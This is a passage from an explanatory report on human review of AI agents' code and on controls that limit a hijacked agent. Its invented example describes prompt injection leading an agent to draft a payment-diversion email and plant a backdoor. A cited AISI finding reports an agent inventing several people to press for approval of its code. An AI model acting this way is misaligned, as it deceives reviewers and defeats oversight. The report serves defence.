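The type of participation differed more. Among pull requests with a recorded review, people alone reviewed 25.2% of those by human authors but only 8.1% of those by agents. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people. This may help explain why *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 278,790 review conversations, found that people exchanged more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A longer conversation can reflect closer scrutiny,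 but also a reviewer directing the agent's work.

Reviewers may also become less careful with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests during seven months of 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. From the first tenth to the last, the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

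Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers inspect code less after repeated good experiences. They found no sign that reviewers had become more lenient in general. In the same repositories, the approval rate for people's pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' pull requests rose. Agents' changes also stayed about the same size.

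But the agents may have improved. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. They argue that fewer comments point to less effort, but better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The median time between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because the queue was longer rather than because reviewers read more closely. The data are consistent with habituation but don't establish it. A company could test for it by checking whether experienced reviewers miss more known flaws.

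### The growing number of changes

Chen and colleagues cite GitHub figures showing that monthly commits more than doubled, from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August. Developers and agents also merged nearly 130 million pull requests a month.

The time spent reviewing each change would have halved in four months if reviewed changes had grown as fast as commits and people had spent the same total time on review. The figures don't show that either happened. One pull request can contain many commits, and many commits are never reviewed, for example in personal projects. GitHub's total for merged pull requests doesn't show how fast they grew. There may also be more reviewers, or more changes that need little attention.

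By a rough calculation, spending five minutes reviewing each of 130 million pull requests a month would take nearly 11 million hours, the full working time of about 68,000 people. At 37 minutes each, the median for unaided reviews in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, it would take about 500,000 people. The world has tens of millions of software developers, so this would be possible in principle, but that total doesn't show whether the people who understand a particular project have the time.

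In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from agents. Half required extra human review for high-risk changes, but only 20% kept logs or audited what their agents had done.

Each change may also take more work to review. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports CodeRabbit's analysis of 470 pull requests, which found an average of 10.83 issues in those written with AI and 6.45 in those written by people. CodeRabbit sells automated review, and automated tools flagged the issues, so some may be false alarms, but even those take time to check.

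### Are people the last reliable check?

The best argument for human review is that people can use information that an attacker doesn't control. They can phone a colleague about a payment, run suspicious code in isolation or remember that nobody asked for a feature. In the myNetwork case, a student and a maintainer stopped a malicious change that no automated check had blocked. People may also notice flaws that all current models miss, though no one has tested people and models on the same changes.

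People are unreliable at spotting hidden problems, though. More than half the staff at San Diego clicked on at least one of eight phishing emails, and reviewers who were not told to look for security problems found 12% of the flaws in the 2022 experiment. These people had no particular reason to be suspicious, and the same would normally be true of people receiving a message or code change from a familiar agent.

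How much a human reviewer adds depends on whether that person actually searches for problems. Suppose an automated reviewer catches 75% of vulnerabilities, about the rate of the best recent models on SecPRBench, and a person then checks everything it passes:

| What the person does | Vulnerabilities that get past both |
|---|---|
| Accepts the tool's verdict | 25% |
| Reviews the change with no security instruction | 22% |
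| Looks specifically for security problems | 12% |

The last two rows use the average rates from the 2022 experiment and assume that people find the flaws the tool misses as easily as other flaws. The missed flaws are probably harder for people to find too, so the benefit of human review would be smaller than shown. Even so, a person who looks for security problems could halve the number of missed vulnerabilities, while a routine approval would barely reduce it.

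Few teams can review every change this carefully, so it makes sense to reserve such review for changes that could do the most damage, such as those that affect logins, payments or software releases. Sorting changes by what they can affect is safer than sorting them by how suspicious they look, because a competent attacker will try to make a malicious change look routine. Similarly, an employee who has to confirm every change of bank details by phone can stop a fraudulent payment without recognising the phishing email.

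## Rules and permissions that limit a compromised agent

A company can limit the damage from a compromised agent, even if nobody recognises the attack, by restricting what the agent's account can do and making risky actions wait for approval from someone the agent does not control. On 1 May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies published joint guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, according to a passage quoted by TinyFish, a company that builds web agents.

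That advice is expert judgement, and so is much of the support for the safeguards below. Some of these safeguards also appear in a standard, and measurements support a few. Trials are difficult because attacks on any one company are rare, so a rule could work for years without producing evidence that it does.

### Separate identities and stronger logins

Least privilege means giving an account only the access its job requires. This is hard when an agent works through an employee's account, because the agent can access everything the employee can. An agent that sorts invoices under a finance manager's account could also read salary letters and release payments. If the agent has its own account, the company can limit that account to the invoice folder and shut it down without locking out the manager.

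Microsoft's advice to give every agent its own identity is expert judgement. It is consistent with the joint guidance, which according to TechInformed covers five areas of risk, including privilege and accountability. Least privilege has also been tested. In trials by Wu and colleagues, limiting agents to the tools each task needed cut successful mailbox attacks by almost two thirds. The remaining attacks presumably used tools that the task did need, and a separate account would not have prevented them either.

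Phishing-resistant login protects against stolen passwords. A hardware security key responds only to the website where its owner registered it, so a fake login page captures nothing an attacker could reuse. A six-digit code from a phone is weaker, because an employee can type it into the fake page and the attacker can enter it on the real one seconds later. An early version of SLSA, an industry standard for protecting software against tampering, lists a hardware key as an example of a login that resists stolen credentials.

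Such keys also protect the people who receive an agent's phishing mail, since a password alone no longer opens their accounts. An agent cannot physically touch a key, so it usually logs in with an access token. Anyone who copies the token has the agent's access until the token expires, so short-lived tokens are safer. No form of login stops prompt injection, because the attacker acts through an agent that is already logged in.

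### Limits on outgoing mail

A company can let an agent write drafts that only a person can send. The account's permissions, or the software that carries out the agent's requests, must enforce this restriction, because a hijacked agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt. The agent then can't send mail that no person has seen, but the person may still send a deceptive draft after a quick glance, particularly after seeing many harmless ones. How often this would happen is unknown, so the case for draft-only access rests on expert judgement.

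A list of permitted recipients works without anyone having to monitor it. An agent that sends payment reminders only needs to write to customers with unpaid invoices, so the mail system can refuse every other address, though those customers remain exposed. A general assistant also needs to write to new people, so a company might let it write freely to a few regular contacts and hold all other messages as drafts. The case for limiting recipients also rests on expert judgement, because the trials by Wu and colleagues restricted the agents' tools rather than their recipients.

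The evidence for limits on volume comes from Cisco Talos's investigations, which do not show how many attacks a limit would have stopped. In one case, attackers sent more than 6,600 emails from a single mailbox, which would have taken over two months under a cap of 100 messages a day. However, an attacker who sends only one message, such as an email to an accountant, would stay under any cap.

### Out-of-band confirmation

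The best place to stop a fraudulent payment is at the payment step. Under an out-of-band confirmation rule, the finance team phones to confirm any change to bank details before making it. The team uses a number it already had on file, because the attacker may have supplied the one in the email.

Whom the team calls also matters. If a message from the chief executive asks for a supplier's payments to go to a new account, the chief executive can confirm sending it, but a letter forged in the supplier's name may have prompted the request, so only the supplier can confirm whether its account has changed.

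Requests for passwords, login codes or extra access need the same treatment. Before resetting a login, for example, the help desk can call the employee back on the number in the staff directory.

The second channel has to be one the agent cannot use. If an agent can post in the company chat under an employee's name, a chat message from that employee confirms nothing. Software can also imitate a familiar voice on the phone, but this helps an attacker much less when the finance team places the call.

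Support for out-of-band confirmation, such as a phone call, comes from expert judgement. Barracuda's staged attack illustrates why an email reply is not enough, but it does not measure how many frauds a phone call would prevent.

### Narrow credentials for coding agents

GitHub applies least privilege to its Copilot cloud agent, which writes code on remote machines. According to GitHub, only people with write access to a repository can give the agent tasks, and it does not receive comments from anyone else. It can add code to only one branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main version unchanged until someone merges the branch. It cannot approve or merge a pull request, and a firewall restricts its access to the internet.

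GitHub's documentation describes the limits but not how many attacks they stop. The only evidence of how well they work comes from individual cases, such as the attack on Amazon Q, which an overly broad token made possible, and the attack on Datadog, which was limited by narrow permissions.

The hostile code at Datadog ran within seconds, too soon for any reviewer to step in. By default, GitHub prevents this with its own agent by holding automated build and test jobs until a person with write access approves them, because the jobs may have access to passwords and keys. The wait also delays the agent's test results, so GitHub gave administrators a setting to skip the approval, while acknowledging the risk (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Before using the setting, a company should make sure that those jobs have no access to valuable keys.

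These protections cover GitHub's hosted agent. A coding agent on a developer's laptop typically has the developer's own access unless the company restricts it.

### Can an AI reviewer's approval count?

An approval rule requires a set number of approvals before anyone can merge a change. In 2025, GitHub stated in its documentation that Copilot's code reviewer always left a comment rather than an approval, so its reviews did not count toward the required number.

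GitHub administrators can now allow Copilot to submit approvals that count towards the required number in the same way as a teammate's, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026). The feature is in public preview and is off by default. Administrators can turn it on for an organisation or a single repository, and can restrict it to certain files. In a repository that requires one approval, turning it on can mean that no second person has to look at a change.

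GitHub advises users to add a human review to Copilot's. A team at the UK's Ministry of Justice tells its developers that Copilot's comments do not replace the existing approval process. Copilot's reviewer also skips some types of file and reads its instructions from the version under review, so changes to package lists and to those instructions should always require a person's approval.

In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. A person must still review and merge that agent's work, but GitHub's documentation does not make clear whether Copilot's approval could count towards the required number. Administrators who turn on AI approvals should test this before relying on the rule.

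### Can the person who set the task approve the result?

A person who asks GitHub's own agent for a pull request can approve it, but GitHub does not count that approval towards the required number. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that another reviewer has to approve the change before anyone can merge it.

Without this restriction, one person could get around the approval rule. GitHub does not let developers approve their own pull requests, but a developer could have an agent write the change and then approve it as if it were a colleague's work. A dishonest employee or an attacker who had taken over an employee's account could do this.

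Even an honest employee is not an independent check on a change if a hostile bug report persuaded them to assign the task, because the change will probably look reasonable to them too. A colleague who was not involved in assigning the task is more likely to ask why the project needs the change.

Requiring approval from an independent account also makes an attack harder. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over any one account. If a merge requires two accounts and the break-ins are independent, the chance of controlling both is 0.04%. If a single hijacked agent can use both accounts, the chance is still 2%. So no agent should hold credentials for an account that can approve its work. Using different account names is not enough. AISI found that one agent used several invented people to press for approval of its code.

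GitHub describes the restriction on task-setters only for its own agent. When another company's agent submits code from a separate account, GitHub may have no record of who gave it the task. Requiring two human approvals largely solves the problem, because at least one must come from someone other than the task-setter.

The SLSA standard's *Source* requirements call for two trusted persons to review every change to a protected branch at Level 4, so that nobody can change the software alone. The early version of SLSA defines trusted persons as people with authority to maintain the project, which appears to rule out an AI reviewer. The standard is based on agreement among experts rather than a measured fall in attacks.

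### Owners for sensitive files

Companies can set stricter rules for files where a bad change would do the most harm, such as those that control logins. GitHub's *About code owners* explains how a project can list people or teams as owners of particular files and require an owner's approval for any change to them. Approval from one owner is enough, even if a file has several. The list is itself a file in the repository, so it needs an owner too. Otherwise, someone could weaken the protection by editing it.

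The newer rule in GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) can require more than one approval. In GitHub's example, any change to the login code needs two reviews from the security team. Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, recommends that its customers require approval from a team of trusted people. This guarantees a human approval even in a repository where Copilot's approvals count. GitHub documents the rule, but its value against attackers is a matter of expert judgement.

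Settings can leave gaps in all of these rules. An attacker who controls an agent could wait for an approval and then add more code. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes an option that cancels approvals when the content of a pull request changes, and recommends it over less strict alternatives for anyone worried about this attack. By default, any account with write access can also report that an automated check has passed, but administrators can specify which application's report to accept.

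Exemptions from these rules are another gap. In 2025 the Copilot agent could not sign its commits, so it did not work in repositories that required signatures. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) announced that administrators could exempt the agent from chosen rules. The agent has signed all its commits since April 2026, so administrators who granted an exemption for that reason can now withdraw it.

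### Signed records of who changed what

A digital signature on a commit links it to the account that made it. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the signature on a Copilot commit shows that the agent made it and that nobody has altered it since. GitHub also lists the requester as co-author and links each commit to the agent's session log.

Like email authentication, a signature is evidence of where code came from but not of whether it is safe, since a hijacked agent signs harmful code too. Signatures do stop someone from passing off other code as the agent's. After an attack, the records also let a company find everything the agent submitted and see who set each task.

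A fuller record covers how a change got into the software, including whether the required reviews took place. The SLSA standard calls this source provenance and requires it to be hard to tamper with. If a company's release system rejects any version without a complete record, an attacker with a stolen credential can't simply skip review. The record only protects users if it is checked. The unauthorised version of Cline went straight to a public registry, so a record of the project's reviews would have helped only if users' software had checked for one.

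### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a company installs a new version on a few machines first, then on the rest if nothing goes wrong. If a company with 10,000 servers starts with 1%, a harmful change reaches 100 of them at first. GitHub can also require a successful trial in a test environment before a merge.

Releasing code in stages limits the damage only if someone notices a problem during the early stage. Code that quietly copies a few access keys may not attract attention the way a server crash would, and an attacker can make harmful code wait until the release is complete. The evidence that staged release helps is expert judgement, with some support from cases. For example, stable versions of Linux adopt new software slowly, so the XZ Utils backdoor was discovered before it had reached most of them.

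Rollback means returning to the last good version. It is quick if the company has kept that version and practised the switch, but it does not recover stolen data. The company must also replace every password and key that the harmful code could have read. This step is easy to get wrong, as Cline's developers found.

### One hijacked agent, two attacks

In an invented example, a company's agent has its own account, answers routine mail for an engineering manager and fixes bugs. An attacker hijacks the agent with hostile text in an incoming email. The attacker wants to divert the company's next payment to a supplier and put a backdoor in the company's product.

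The agent drafts an email telling the finance team that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. Strong login doesn't prevent this, because the agent is already logged in. But the finance team is not on the agent's list of permitted recipients, so the message stays in the drafts folder. Suppose the manager then sends it along with 20 routine drafts. It now comes from a real colleague, passes email authentication and is part of a mailing far too small to reach any volume limit. The finance team believes it, but company rules require a call to the supplier even when nobody is suspicious. The supplier replies that its account has not changed, and the payment is stopped.

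The agent also adds a few harmful lines to a fix for the login page. That change meets a different set of rules:

| Rule | Effect on the harmful change |
|---|---|
| The agent can write only to its own branch | The main version stays as it was |
| Build jobs wait for a person's permission | The code cannot read the keys in the build system |
| AI approvals do not count for login files | The AI reviewer approves, with no effect |
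| The task-setter's approval does not count | The manager approves, with no effect |
| Two members of the security team must approve | The merge waits until both have reviewed the change |
| New versions go to 1% of servers first | If both reviewers miss the harmful lines, few servers run them at first |

The approval rules hold up the code change, but the company depends on its reviewers to judge whether it is harmful. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, people who were looking for security problems found 54% of flaws. If two such reviewers missed flaws independently, about 21% of flaws would get past both, and probably more if an attacker had hidden them.

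The phone call is a stronger check because the supplier knows the right answer. The company has no outsider to call who knows whether a piece of code is safe, so limits on what the code can reach after release matter more.

### Delay and approval fatigue

Each approval takes time, and people who approve the same kind of request all day may stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. The best field evidence in code review is the study by Yu and colleagues, which is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't establish it. The claim that fatigue is a risk for email drafts is based on expert judgement.

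Human approval is probably more practical when few messages need it. If an agent writes 300 emails a day and a person spends 20 seconds checking each one, the work takes 100 minutes, and the person will soon start skimming. If the agent can send routine mail to permitted recipients without approval, and only 5% of messages need checking, the work takes five minutes.

If a team has 500 pull requests a week and each review takes ten minutes, requiring a second approval for all of them would add about 83 hours a week, the working time of two people. Requiring it only for the 50 that affect sensitive files would add about eight hours.

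Phoning suppliers to confirm changes to their bank details is cheap by comparison. A company that makes 40 such changes a month and spends ten minutes on each call would use 80 hours a year. At $50 an hour, that costs $4,000, so the calls would pay for themselves if they prevented one $250,000 loss every 60 years.

Waiting for review can also weaken security. In the data from Yu and colleagues, the median wait for a review of an agent's pull request had grown to 13.5 hours, which is a long time if the change repairs a flaw that attackers are already using. Companies therefore need an emergency route, ideally one that only a few named people can open, with a record of each use and a full review the next day. No agent should be able to open it, since a hijacked agent could describe any change as urgent.

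Limits on recipients, volume, branches and tokens take some work to set up, but then need little attention until the agent's job changes. If a company sets these limits first, people will have fewer requests to approve and will be more likely to read them.
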